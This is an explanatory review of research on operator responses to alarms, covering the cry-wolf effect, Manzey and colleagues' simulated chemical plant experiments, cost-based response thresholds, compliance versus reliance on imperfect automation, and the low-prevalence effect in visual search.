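Alarms that sound urgent may weaken the cry-wolf effect. Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms that sounded urgent, and that urgency reduced the harm done by unreliability. However, designers can't make every alarm sound urgent, because operators then couldn't tell from the sound which ones matter most.

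The 10% figure for all-or-none responding doesn't hold in every experiment. Ten years after the dissertation, Bliss reviewed his own experiments and found all-or-none responding in at most 12% of participants when they could check alarms, and in up to 52% when they couldn't. All of those alarms were true at least half the time.

### Alarms that nobody can check

Manzey and colleagues extended the range down to alarms that were true only one time in ten, in four experiments with a total of 256 participants. In the first, 56 students acted as operators of a simulated chemical plant. They calculated chemical orders in their heads and checked the quality of the plant's product. About six containers a minute arrived for inspection, each with a green or red light from an automatic detector. The student had five seconds to decide, based only on the light, whether to send the container for rework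 or let it pass.

The detector caught 80% of the faulty containers and gave a false alarm for 40% of the good ones. The five groups differed only in the share of containers that were faulty, which ranged from 5% to 81% and gave predictive values from 0.1 to 0.9. Everyone practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw the detector's true record. A right decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and a correct order earned 1.5. The points determined a cash bonus.

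In the second half of the session, students responded to about 16% of alarms at a predictive value of 0.1 and to almost all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. The paper gives the totals for each kind of behaviour, and the split at each predictive value follows from its statistical tests:

| Predictive value | Students | Ignored over 90% of alarms | Responded to some | Responded to 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
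| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored over 90% of them. Another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

The group averages do not show these differences between students. At a predictive value of 0.3, the five students with a mixed strategy responded to 47% of alarms on average, one responded to nearly all and five to almost none, so the group average was about 30%. The group therefore appears to match its response rate to the predictive value, though fewer than half of the students did anything like that. At 0.1, the one student who responded to every alarm accounts for about half of the 16% average.

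Four years earlier, Wiczorek and Manzey described what appear to be the same 56 people in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* and interpreted the averages at the lower predictive values as a kind of probability matching. The later paper corrects that interpretation by looking at individuals. Bliss's 90% is a proportion of people, so it does not have this problem, but it comes from a different task with different instructions. Manzey's students had heard a buzzer after each practice mistake and seen the detector's record, both of which may have made the odds harder to overlook.

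Even the students who used mixed strategies only roughly matched their response rates to the share of alarms that were true. They responded to 20% of alarms at a predictive value of 0.1 and to 66% at 0.5, whereas matching would have meant 10% and 50%. These averages come from four and seven students, respectively.

Ignoring alarms left more time for other work. The students whose alarms were true half the time or less completed more orders than those whose alarms were mostly true. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, the pilots who got more false alerts likewise complied less and tracked better.

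To test whether people ignore an alarm because they have stopped trusting it, Wiczorek and Manzey asked students to rate their trust and to estimate how often the alarm was right. The estimates were fairly accurate, though too high for the alarm that was right 10% of the time and too low for those that were right 70% and 90% of the time. They predicted response rates better than trust did (correlations of 0.65 and 0.35), and trust did not explain the link between the estimates and the responses. Trust was lowest for the alarm that was right half the time, and somewhat higher for the one that was right 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that the ratings mostly measured how predictable the alarm was. Someone can be quite confident in an alarm that is usually wrong because they know what to expect from it.

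Trust may matter more when people can also judge the evidence for themselves. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students sorted products by the length of bars on a screen. Half had help from a detector whose advice was right 90% of the time, more often than they could be on their own. The more these students trusted the detector, the more they relied on it and the better their decisions were. Wiczorek and Manzey's students had no judgment of their own to compare with the red light, so trust could make less difference to how they responded.

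### The case for ignoring alarms

Manzey and colleagues argue that the students who ignored nearly every alarm at low predictive values made a rational choice. The argument has three premises:

1. The operator can't tell true alarms from false ones.
2. Ignoring a true alarm costs as much as responding to a false one.
3. The operator's aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible.

Because of the first premise, any rule for choosing which alarms to respond to picks true and false ones in the same proportion. Write p for the predictive value and r for the share of alarms the operator responds to. Correct decisions are responses to true alarms and non-responses to false ones, so

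share of correct decisions = r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p)

If p is below one half, each additional response is more likely to be wrong than right, and the best r is 0. If p is above one half, the best r is 1. A value in between never does better than the better of the two ends. For three strategies, the shares of correct decisions are:

| Share of alarms that are true | Ignore all | Match | Respond to all |
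|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |

When 25% of alarms are true, a person who matches that rate by responding to 25% of alarms catches some true ones that someone who ignores every alarm would miss. But they also respond to three false alarms for each true one.

The loss in the experiment was large enough to matter. At a predictive value of 0.3, a student saw about 47 alarms in a block of 100 containers. Responding to a random 47% of those alarms makes about 51% of decisions correct, compared with 70% for ignoring them all. This adds about nine wrong decisions per block, each of which loses two points instead of earning two. The total loss is about 36 points, as much as 24 completed orders earned.

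When half of the alarms are true, the strategy doesn't affect the number of correct decisions, and ignoring the alarms saves time. So the four students who ignored nearly all of these alarms lost nothing under the rules of the experiment.

### Why people match anyway

Manzey and colleagues think that students with mixed strategies were reluctant to do nothing when an alarm sounded, and compromised between their two tasks. The students may also have hoped to catch some real faults by chance. They would catch some, but with the downside worked out above.

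Wiczorek and Meyer propose another explanation for poor use of detectors, which might apply here. The students in their study often overruled a detector that was better than they were, though less often if they learned after each decision whether it was right. They also followed a detector that was worse than they were, even with this feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people see the work as teamwork, in which both partners should contribute, without settling who is responsible for what. Someone who thinks this way might feel that obeying every alarm, or none, leaves one partner with nothing to do.

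Operators can also have a sensible reason, unrelated to matching, for responding to some alarms and ignoring others. As in the experiments on delay, a student might respond to a doubtful alarm between two sums and ignore the next one because it sounds in the middle of a sum. The response rate then depends on how often the student is free, and could resemble the predictive value by coincidence.

Outside the laboratory, people also have reason to respond now and then, because someone who ignores every alarm may never discover that the detector has improved or that the danger has become more common. In the experiment, the students could learn nothing by responding, because they got no feedback on single decisions after the practice and the odds stayed the same. Habits that serve people well in jobs where the odds change could have lowered the students' scores.

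### When a miss costs more

The second premise, that both errors cost the same, seldom holds for safety alarms. Let M be the extra harm from ignoring a true alarm instead of responding to it, and N the cost of responding to a false one. Ignoring an alarm costs M with probability p. Responding costs N with probability 1 − p. Responding is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × N

which rearranges to

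p > N / (N + M)

The right-hand side is the response threshold, the lowest predictive value at which the operator should respond. It depends only on the costs and is separate from the detector's threshold.

If a miss is as bad as a needless response, the operator should respond when an alarm is more than 50% likely to be true, as in the experiment. This threshold falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad, and to 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, if it is 99 times as bad. With a 1% threshold, the operator should respond to every alarm even if 98 in 100 are false.

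The detector in the example at the start, which sounded 10,098 times in a million periods and was right 99 times, falls almost exactly on this line. Responding to every alarm means 9,999 needless responses. Ignoring every alarm means 99 misses, each as bad as 99 needless responses, so together they are as bad as 9,801. Ignoring is therefore slightly better, but responding would be better if a miss were as bad as 102 needless responses.

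Probability matching is still a poor strategy when misses and needless responses do unequal harm. If 10% of alarms are true and a miss is 99 times as harmful as a needless response, the average harm per alarm, measured in needless responses, is 0.9 for someone who responds to every alarm, 9.9 for someone who ignores them all, and 9.0 for someone who matches. Matching means responding to one alarm in ten, which is nearly as harmful as responding to none because it still misses nine events in ten.

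An operator who ignores alarms with a low predictive value may therefore be careless or sensible, depending on the consequences of a miss. Ignoring them earned the most points for correct decisions in Manzey's experiment, but at the same predictive value it would be disastrous where a miss means an explosion. The students' behaviour is good evidence that people notice how likely an alarm is to be true. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a gas leak alarm, because they knew that missing a real problem and responding to a false alarm had the same effect on their scores.

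### Letting people check

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment dropped the first premise, that true and false alarms look alike. Eighty new students did the same two tasks, but could open a menu, select the container and see an image of its heat distribution, which always showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their orders.

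The researchers expected the most checks at a predictive value of 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to guess, and few at 0.1 or 0.9, where the obvious guess is right nine times in ten. As expected, students mostly responded without checking at 0.9. But at 0.1, they checked nearly every alarm, even though nine in ten checks only confirmed that the alarm was false. The cry-wolf effect had almost vanished. Of the 32 students with predictive values of 0.1 and 0.3, two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block, and none ignored more than 90%.

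Checking made students more accurate with mostly false alarms than with mostly true ones. They decided correctly on 98% of alarms when 10% were true and 95% when 30% were true, but on only 82% when 70% were true and 87% when 90% were true. Students with mostly true alarms obeyed many of them without checking, and so reworked good containers.

Checking took time from the other task. With predictive values of 0.5 or less, students completed an average of 60.5 orders, compared with 74.7 in the experiment without checks. Manzey and colleagues call checking at low predictive values "over-checking". A rough calculation for the 0.1 group suggests that they are right, but not by much. These students saw about 42 alarms in a block of 100 containers. Ignoring every alarm would have been correct for 90% of them, and checking raised that to 98%, a gain of about three decisions or 13 points. Completing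 14 fewer orders lost them 21 points. Some of the lost orders were probably due to checks on green lights, which were common in two of the three groups included in the average, so the real loss for the 0.1 group may be smaller or even zero. At 0.3, checking gained about 47 points and was well worth the time.

Let p be the alarm's predictive value, and let M, N and K be the losses from a miss, a needless response and a check. If the check always gives the right answer, it is better than ignoring the alarm when p × M > K, and better than obeying it when (1 − p) × N > K. Suppose that M is 99 times N, and K is a tenth of N. Then checking is the best choice for any predictive value between about 0.1% and 90%. For most alarms about rare and serious events, ignoring and obeying are both poor choices if a conclusive check is available and K is small.

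Both conditions are hard to meet. The simulated image was never wrong, but a real gauge may share a fault with the sensor that set off the alarm. Students had only five seconds to decide whether to check, but once they opened the check they could take as long as they liked while the container waited. A pilot with another aircraft approaching doesn't have unlimited time. If checking delays the response to a true alarm, K should include the harm from that delay.

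It is also unclear how far the result extends to rarer events. At a predictive value of 10%, a student who checked everything found about four faulty containers in a block of about 13 minutes, or one every three minutes. That may be enough reward to keep someone checking. At a predictive value of 1% and one alarm an hour, an operator who checked every alarm would find a real event about once every 100 hours.

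### Longer checks and more work

In the third experiment, Manzey and colleagues made the check harder by having the 60 students inspect both temperature and pressure, which raised the time for a full check from about 8 seconds to 14. The students checked somewhat less often overall, but the pattern across predictive values was the same. Checking remained the most common response to alarms with predictive values up to 0.7. Only three students, one in each of the groups at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, ignored more than 80% of the alarms.

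This suggests that the willingness to check is robust, though the longer check may not have slowed the students much. They completed about 59 orders, about as many as in the first block of the experiment with short checks. They would probably have completed fewer if the extra six seconds had taken time away from the orders.

Adding a third task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the short check again and also had to change the coolant in pairs of tanks by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. Each change took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. At a predictive value of 0.1, students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored over 90%. At 0.7, they obeyed most alarms without checking. Checking was the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

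Higher workload therefore made people check less and rely more on how often the alarms were right, ignoring those that were usually false and obeying those that were usually true. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier research that shows both tendencies. Bliss and Dunn (2000) found a stronger cry-wolf effect under high workload, while two other groups found that busy people were more willing to follow decision aids that were right 60% to 70% of the time.

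Only one of those tendencies applies to an operator whose alarms are mostly false. An alarm system that works well on a quiet shift because operators check every alarm can lose most of its value on a busy one, even if the detector and the operators' opinion of it stay the same. A trial run with spare staff would not reveal this. Manzey and colleagues recommend making alarms easy to check and keeping operators' workload moderate, and the fourth experiment suggests that easy checks alone are not enough when predictive values are very low.

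### Whose costs count

The students who checked too often worried more about misses than the scoring justified. At a predictive value of 0.9, they obeyed most alarms without checking and accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container. At 0.1, ignoring an alarm carried the same 10% risk of error and the same penalty, but they checked to avoid that risk. Even the busy students in the fourth experiment checked more at 0.3 than at 0.7, although ignoring an alarm at 0.3 was as risky as obeying one at 0.7.

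One possible reason is that the students were thinking about a chemical plant, where letting a fault through sounds worse than making an unnecessary repair. Manzey and colleagues also suggest an action bias, meaning that people find a mistake easier to accept if they made it by following an alarm than by doing nothing. They take the term from other research on decisions, including a study of football goalkeepers facing penalty kicks.

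In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer told half of 72 students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The task was the same for everyone. The students saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained a 3, with advice from an imperfect detector. Under both stories, they gained ten points for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and could give up two points to look again for three seconds. A second look was therefore worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

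Students who thought they were screening for cancer bought more second looks. Most of the difference came from those whose detector was prone to false alarms, though the evidence for that pattern is only just statistically significant. The two versions also used different signal colors, red and green in one and two shades of blue in the other. Still, people seem to judge for themselves how bad a miss would be, and a designer can't set that judgment with a bonus scheme alone.

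An operator can give a miss more or less weight than the plant does. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad for the plant as a needless response, so the plant's response threshold is 1%. The operator, who has to catch up on other work after each false alarm and will bear only part of the blame for an accident, might count a miss as only four times as bad, which makes the operator's threshold 20%. If 10% of alarms are true, ignoring them is better for the operator but much worse for the plant. Over 100 alarms, responding to all of them means 90 needless responses, while ignoring them all means 10 misses, which are as bad for the plant as 990 needless responses.

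Telling the operator to take alarms more seriously doesn't change how bad a miss or a needless response is for the operator or the plant. The plant could instead take on some of the operator's burden, for example by having a colleague cover the other work during a response, or by never criticising someone for responding to a false alarm. If a needless response became a fifth as bad for the operator, a miss would count as 20 times as bad as a needless response. The threshold for responding would then fall to just under 5%, low enough for the operator to respond to alarms that are true 10% of the time.

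Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders to respond to every alarm, whatever its predictive value, where nobody can check the alarm and a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airlines already have such orders for the collision-avoidance system in their cockpits, and Manzey and colleagues say they are also usual in the control rooms of chemical plants.

For alarms that are true more than half the time and can't be checked, they would go further and automate the response, since people obey nearly all of those alarms anyway. That advice also depends on the costs. If the response is to shut down a plant, a needless shutdown might cost three times as much as the fault it was meant to prevent, and the response threshold would then be 75%. If the alarm were true only 60% of the time, shutting down every time it sounded would do more harm than good, whether the shutdown was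 automatic or carried out by an operator.

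## Whether false alarms do more harm than missed events

An alarm system also affects what people do while it is silent. In the chemical plant experiments, students acted on the detector's output both when they let a container with a green light pass and when they sent one with a red light for rework. Moving the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms increases misses, and vice versa, so a designer needs to know how each kind of error changes operators' behaviour.

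### Compliance and reliance

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts. Compliance means taking the prescribed action when an alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action, and not checking, while it is silent. Students in the experiment ran a simulated production process aided by a two-state warning. They partly adjusted to the warning's validity but kept responding to warnings that carried no information, which were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the data the students were judging. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) developed the distinction between compliance and reliance into a general analysis.

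For example, two pilots might each have a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. The first pilot's detector often misses ice but almost never gives a false alarm. She turns on the carburettor heat as soon as the light comes on, and checks the temperature gauge every few minutes while the light is off, so her compliance is high and her reliance is low. The second pilot's detector has never missed ice but lights up in any damp air. He finishes what he is doing before he responds to the light, and doesn't check the gauge while the light is off, so his compliance is low and his reliance is high.

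Both pilots are behaving sensibly. The chance that there is ice (the PPV) matters when the light is on, and the chance that there is none (the NPV) matters when it is off. In principle, compliance should therefore depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. The independence claim is that people actually behave this way, so that false alarms lower only compliance and misses lower only reliance.

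### Evidence from simulated unmanned aircraft

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested the claim in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft, searched for targets on the ground and watched the aircraft's gauges for failures, which an alert was meant to help them detect. According to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, there were ten real failures, and the imperfect alerts added either five false alarms or five misses. Participants handled failures worse when the alert gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

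Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used a similar simulation and recorded where student pilots looked. One alert made three false alarms and one miss over ten failures, and another made three misses and one false alarm. The researchers measured viewing time in quiet periods, when the pilots could rely on the alert, and the delay before the first look at the gauges when a failure or an alert interrupted a busy period:

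| Alert | Share of viewing time on the gauges | Delay before first look |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s |
| Prone to misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s |

The delays fit the independence claim well. Pilots whose alert was prone to misses looked at the gauges as quickly as those with a perfect alert, while false alarms delayed the first look by more than 11 seconds. False alarms also made pilots examine the gauges for longer before responding. In busy periods, pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms caught 42% of failures, compared with 92% for pilots with no alert.

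The viewing times fit less well. The alert prone to false alarms caught nine failures in ten, yet its users spent about twice as much time looking at the gauges as users of the perfect alert, and nearly as much as pilots with no alert. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had caused a general distrust. But this alert did miss one failure, so some checking was justified. The viewing times are also rough, since the published percentages for the four parts of the display add up to between 104% and 111%.

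Research on cars gives the independence claim some further support. Zhao (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, cites a study by Sanchez and colleagues in which false alarms harmed driving performance and misses harmed performance on a secondary task.

### A stronger test

The aircraft experiments had two weaknesses. Participants experienced only a few errors of each kind, and the other tasks were not sensitive enough to show small shifts of attention. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) addressed both in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that they published as a journal article the following year. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge's permitted range changed with each 30-second trial, and the student had to press a key if the reading left that range, which it did in half of the 80 scored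 trials.

One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two had a spoken alert that was right in 60% of trials, and the researchers told them which kind of error to expect:

| Alert | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

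Misses had no measurable effect on compliance. When the alert sounded for a real failure, students responded in 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone version, 0.41 seconds with the perfect version, and 1.69 seconds with the version prone to false alarms.

To measure reliance, the researchers looked at tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the aid sounded. But their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group. The other two groups averaged 98 and 131. The text gives 98 for the group without an aid but describes the group with the perfect aid as tracking better, so the two figures are probably swapped. Either way, the students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked much worse than those with the perfect one.

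Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms lower both compliance and reliance, while misses lower only reliance. They also considered false alarms more harmful overall. The gauge task results support this view well, since students with false alarms were slower and less accurate than those with misses. For tracking, the difference between 243 and 182 was not statistically reliable, and each group had only seven or eight students.

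The students may also have tracked poorly because they were preparing for the next alert. The alert prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and was wrong nearly half the time. A student who expected to check an alert within seconds could save time by working out the permitted range in advance. This would take attention from the cursor even if the student fully trusted the silence. Dixon and colleagues doubted that students did this, because those with this alert took longer to decide after it sounded. But they might have taken even longer without preparing. An operator who hears one alarm a month has no such reason to prepare, so this experiment may overstate how much false alarms would reduce that operator's reliance.

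### One kind of trust or two

If false alarms lower both compliance and reliance, the two may reflect a single level of trust in the machine. Dixon and colleagues noted that their results couldn't rule this out. Their students might have trusted the alert with false alarms less than the one with misses, and this could have affected their behaviour both during alarms and during silence.

It would be harder to explain in this way why one group complied less with alarms than another but relied more on silence, because a single level of trust that raises both behaviours can't be both lower and higher in the same group. In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), Rice found roughly this pattern. Participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was between 55% and 100% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. False alarms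 greatly reduced compliance and slightly reduced reliance, while misses greatly reduced reliance and slightly reduced compliance.

Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four models on a similar task, in which people searched images for enemy targets after receiving advice from an automated aid. Only a model with more than one process explained the results. Compliance and reliance therefore seem to be distinct, even though errors that mainly affect one can also affect the other.

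Rice's results differ from those of Dixon and colleagues on whether misses reduce compliance, which might be because the tasks differed. Rice's aid gave a recommendation on every photograph, so a miss was an explicit wrong answer, whereas a miss in Dixon and colleagues' gauge task was only the absence of an alert.

### Changing one predictive value at a time

Showing that false alarms affect reliance requires a change in the PPV that leaves the NPV alone. Most simple changes to an alarm system alter both. The table starts with a detector whose PPV and NPV are both 90%, and applies three changes separately:

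| Change | Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Lower threshold | 50% | 96% | 22% | 82% | 95% |
| Rarer event | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 99% |
| Lower threshold and lower sensitivity | 50% | 92% | 31% | 75% | 90% |

When the threshold is lower or the event is rarer, silence is more trustworthy (a higher NPV) and alarms are less trustworthy (a lower PPV). If operators then check less during silence, the higher NPV may be the reason. If their reliance on silence stays the same, false alarms might be lowering it by as much as the higher NPV raises it. Manzey and colleagues' experiments varied the base rate, so they can't separate these effects. Isolating the effect of the PPV requires changing it while the NPV stays constant, which takes a worse detector as well as a different threshold.

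Dixon and colleagues kept one predictive value at 100% while they lowered the other. This separates the two, but few real systems are perfect in either respect. A perfect cue might also make the other cue's errors stand out. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) therefore avoided perfect cues. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, as in the cancer-screening experiment, and half of the grids contained one. Before each grid, a red or green cue gave the detector's advice. In two groups, the PPV was 90% and the NPV was either 75% or 95%. In the other two, the NPV was 90% and the PPV was either 75% or 95%.

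The students also did the task without cues, which provided a baseline for how readily each person reported a 3. Compliance was how much more readily they reported a 3 after a red cue, and reliance was how much less readily they reported one after a green cue.

Students complied with red cues in every group where compliance was tested, and their compliance did not depend reliably on how often green cues were right (the NPV). Their reliance on green cues did depend on how often red cues were right (the PPV). Students used the green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but when only 75% were right, green cues had no reliable effect on their answers, even though green cues were equally accurate in both groups.

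This is the best evidence that false alarms can reduce reliance, because it doesn't depend on perfect cues or on a change in the NPV. With about 15 students in each group, though, it can't rule out a small effect of misses on compliance. Students in all four groups also used the cues too little, and would have done better to follow the cue every time than to combine it with their own judgment.

### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

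One explanation is that people notice false alarms more, because a false alarm interrupts them and a miss may go undiscovered. *Effects of Response Bias and Judgment Framing* (2011), by Rice and McCarley, supports this, since the asymmetry shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages. But noticeability can't easily explain the results from the digit task, where both kinds of advice appeared as coloured cues and students learned after every picture whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues allow that people may still pay more attention to a red cue than a green one, and so remember its errors better.

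Dixon and colleagues also suggest that conspicuous errors damage trust in the whole system. An operator may conclude that the detector is unreliable without working out which of its signals are affected. The second pilot with the carburettor light, for example, has never had a missed event but now reads the gauge anyway. If so, misses should also reduce compliance somewhat, at least when people know about them. Rice found such a reduction. Dixon's group did not, although their students knew that the alert was prone to misses and caught about 95% of the failures it missed.

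A third possibility is that either kind of error reduces reliance more easily than compliance. Wrongly trusting the detector's silence means missing a real event, whereas responding to a false alarm usually just wastes some effort. Any doubt about the detector might therefore be enough to make people check during silence, even if they still respond to its alarms.

Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) as support for this view. Reducing the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) from 90% to 70% lowered compliance by about 25%, and reducing the share of silences that were correct (the NPV) from 98% to 93% lowered reliance by a similar amount. The two changes are closer in size when measured as relative increases in error. The share of alarms that were false tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences that were wrong rose 3.5-fold, from 2% to 7%. People who react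 to relative changes in error would respond about equally to both.

In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, the detector prone to false alarms had a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 80%. When the task was described as cancer screening, users often took a second look whether the detector raised an alarm or stayed silent. When it was described as tissue sorting, this sign that false alarms were reducing reliance disappeared, as one would expect if people check during silence because they fear a miss.

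Another group, whose detector had a PPV and an NPV of 80%, rechecked more often when it reported no target. Wiczorek and Meyer lean towards fragile reliance partly for this reason. But the group did the same under the tissue-sorting story, in which neither answer was supposed to be worse. The pictures might explain the extra checks, because a student who spots a 3 can stop looking but has to examine all nine blurred digits to be sure there isn't one. After a one-second view, a second look is therefore more useful for confirming that the 3 is absent, regardless of how people feel about misses.

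The three explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If noticeability is the main cause, making false alarms less intrusive would help. If people judge the whole system by its false alarms, showing them separately how often its silence has been correct might restore their reliance on it. If people check because a miss would be disastrous, neither remedy would help much, and they would need a gauge they can read at a glance.

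### Effect sizes across studies

Schuler combined results from 22 publications on experiments in which people did two tasks at once with help from an imperfect aid. When the PPV was 10 percentage points higher, the share of alarms that people obeyed without checking was on average 7.4 points higher. When the NPV was 10 points higher, the share of silences that they accepted without checking was on average 8.9 points higher. The difference between these two increases was not statistically reliable.

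People also checked less as the aid improved. For each 10-point improvement in the aid, checking fell by 5.2 points for alarms and 9.0 points for silences. That difference would fit with reliance being more fragile, but it was only marginally significant. It also came from just three publications on alarms and two on silences.

These figures measure the effect of each predictive value only on the behaviour it should affect. Schuler did not estimate the effect of the PPV on reliance or of the NPV on compliance, so the analysis does not settle the independence claim. Many experiments also change both predictive values together, so the slope for one may include some of the other's effect.

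An earlier synthesis, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), compared people's performance with and without aids in 35 results from about 20 studies to find when an aid is worth having. Schuler reports that reliability explained 41% of the variation, and that below about 70% reliability people did worse with the aid than without it. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) gives the uncertainty around the 70% figure as 65% to 75%.

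Their own experiment shows that the cut-off is not sharp, at least for aids that only miss events. They gave 65 students three tasks, including monitoring engine gauges, and most of the students also had an alarm that caught between 69% and 94% of failures. Even the least reliable alarm helped with monitoring, but its users paid more attention to the gauges and did relatively worse on another task.

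The 70% rule is a poor guide for rare events, because reliability usually means the share of all cases that the aid judges correctly. A detector that never sounds an alarm would be 99.99% reliable by that measure in the worked example at the start.

### Choosing a threshold

If the independence claim is right, a lower threshold makes people respond more slowly to alarms but lets them give more attention to other work when the alarm is silent. That may be a good tradeoff for a pilot who has time to verify an alarm and flies worse with every glance at the gauges, but not for one who has only seconds to respond. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, pilots tracked better with a lower threshold, as the claim predicts.

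If false alarms also reduce reliance, a lower threshold frees less attention than the designer expects, so the best setting is somewhat higher. If reliance is fragile in general, moving the threshold in either direction won't help much, because operators will keep checking until both predictive values are high, which requires a more sensitive detector.

These arguments come from experiments in which events were common. Half of the trials in Dixon's and Wiczorek's experiments contained an event, and Dixon's groups encountered equal numbers of misses and false alarms. In the worked example, the original threshold gives 9,999 false alarms for one miss. Even if a single miss damaged an operator's trust far more than a single false alarm, the false alarms would still dominate the operator's experience.

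If the threshold in that example were raised until half of the alarms were true, the system would miss 19 events in a million periods instead of one. The NPV would hardly change, since only about one silent period in 50,000 would contain an event. Operators would have little reason to check more during silence, and most would rarely learn of a miss, so the extra misses would do little harm to reliance.

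Whether the higher threshold is better overall depends on what share of alarms operators answer. At that setting the detector catches 81 of the 100 events, and if operators answer 95% of alarms, they deal with 77. At the original setting it catches 99, so operators would have to answer 78% of alarms to deal with the same number, even though only one alarm in 102 is true. Operators might do that if they can check an alarm in a few seconds, but probably not if they are busy and can't check.

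Neither figure includes events that operators find without the alarm. Dixon's students found nearly all of the failures that their alert missed, but they knew that it would miss many, and there was a failure in every second trial. Operators are less likely to notice such misses when the alarm is more reliable. Onnasch and colleagues describe a study by Bailey and Scerbo (2007) in which people noticed a smaller share of an alarm system's misses as its reliability increased from 87% to 99.7%.

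## Missing real threats because they are rare

An operator who stops to check an alarm can still misjudge it. The check in Manzey and colleagues' plant experiments was never wrong, but many real checks require judgment. A baggage screener looks for the outline of a knife in an X-ray, and a guard watches a few seconds of video to judge whether a person or a deer shook the fence. People doing this kind of work miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

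Under the prevalence effect, a guard can play the video after a fence alarm and still mistake a clearly visible intruder for a deer. This differs from the cry-wolf effect, in which the guard has stopped believing the alarm and may not play the video at all. An order to check every alarm would make the guard play the video, but it wouldn't help the guard recognise the intruder.

Prevalence here means the share of real targets among the cases a person examines. For someone who examines only alarms, it equals the predictive value. In the worked example at the start, one alarm in 102 is real, which is a low enough prevalence for people to miss many targets.

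### Search experiments with rare targets

The current line of research began with *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). Laboratory searches usually had a target in half of the displays, whereas weapons in baggage and tumours in screening scans are far rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), reports that miss rates have risen from 10% to 30% or 40% in experiments that made targets rarer and changed nothing else.

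A typical experiment comes from Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. They had 141 students look for a T in displays of 24 shapes, where the other shapes were Ls altered to look more like a T. Each student did the task at two prevalence levels:

| Displays with a T | Ts found | False alarms | Average time to answer "absent" when there was no T |
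|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 2% | 6.5 s |
| 10% | 40% | 0.4% | 4.9 s |

When Ts were rare, the students found a smaller share of them, gave fewer false alarms and stopped searching sooner. Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these averages is about 2.3 at 50% prevalence and 2.4 at 10%, so the students had become less willing to report a T but no worse at telling one from the other shapes.

### A stricter criterion

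Like a detector, a person has a threshold for reporting a threat, usually called the criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

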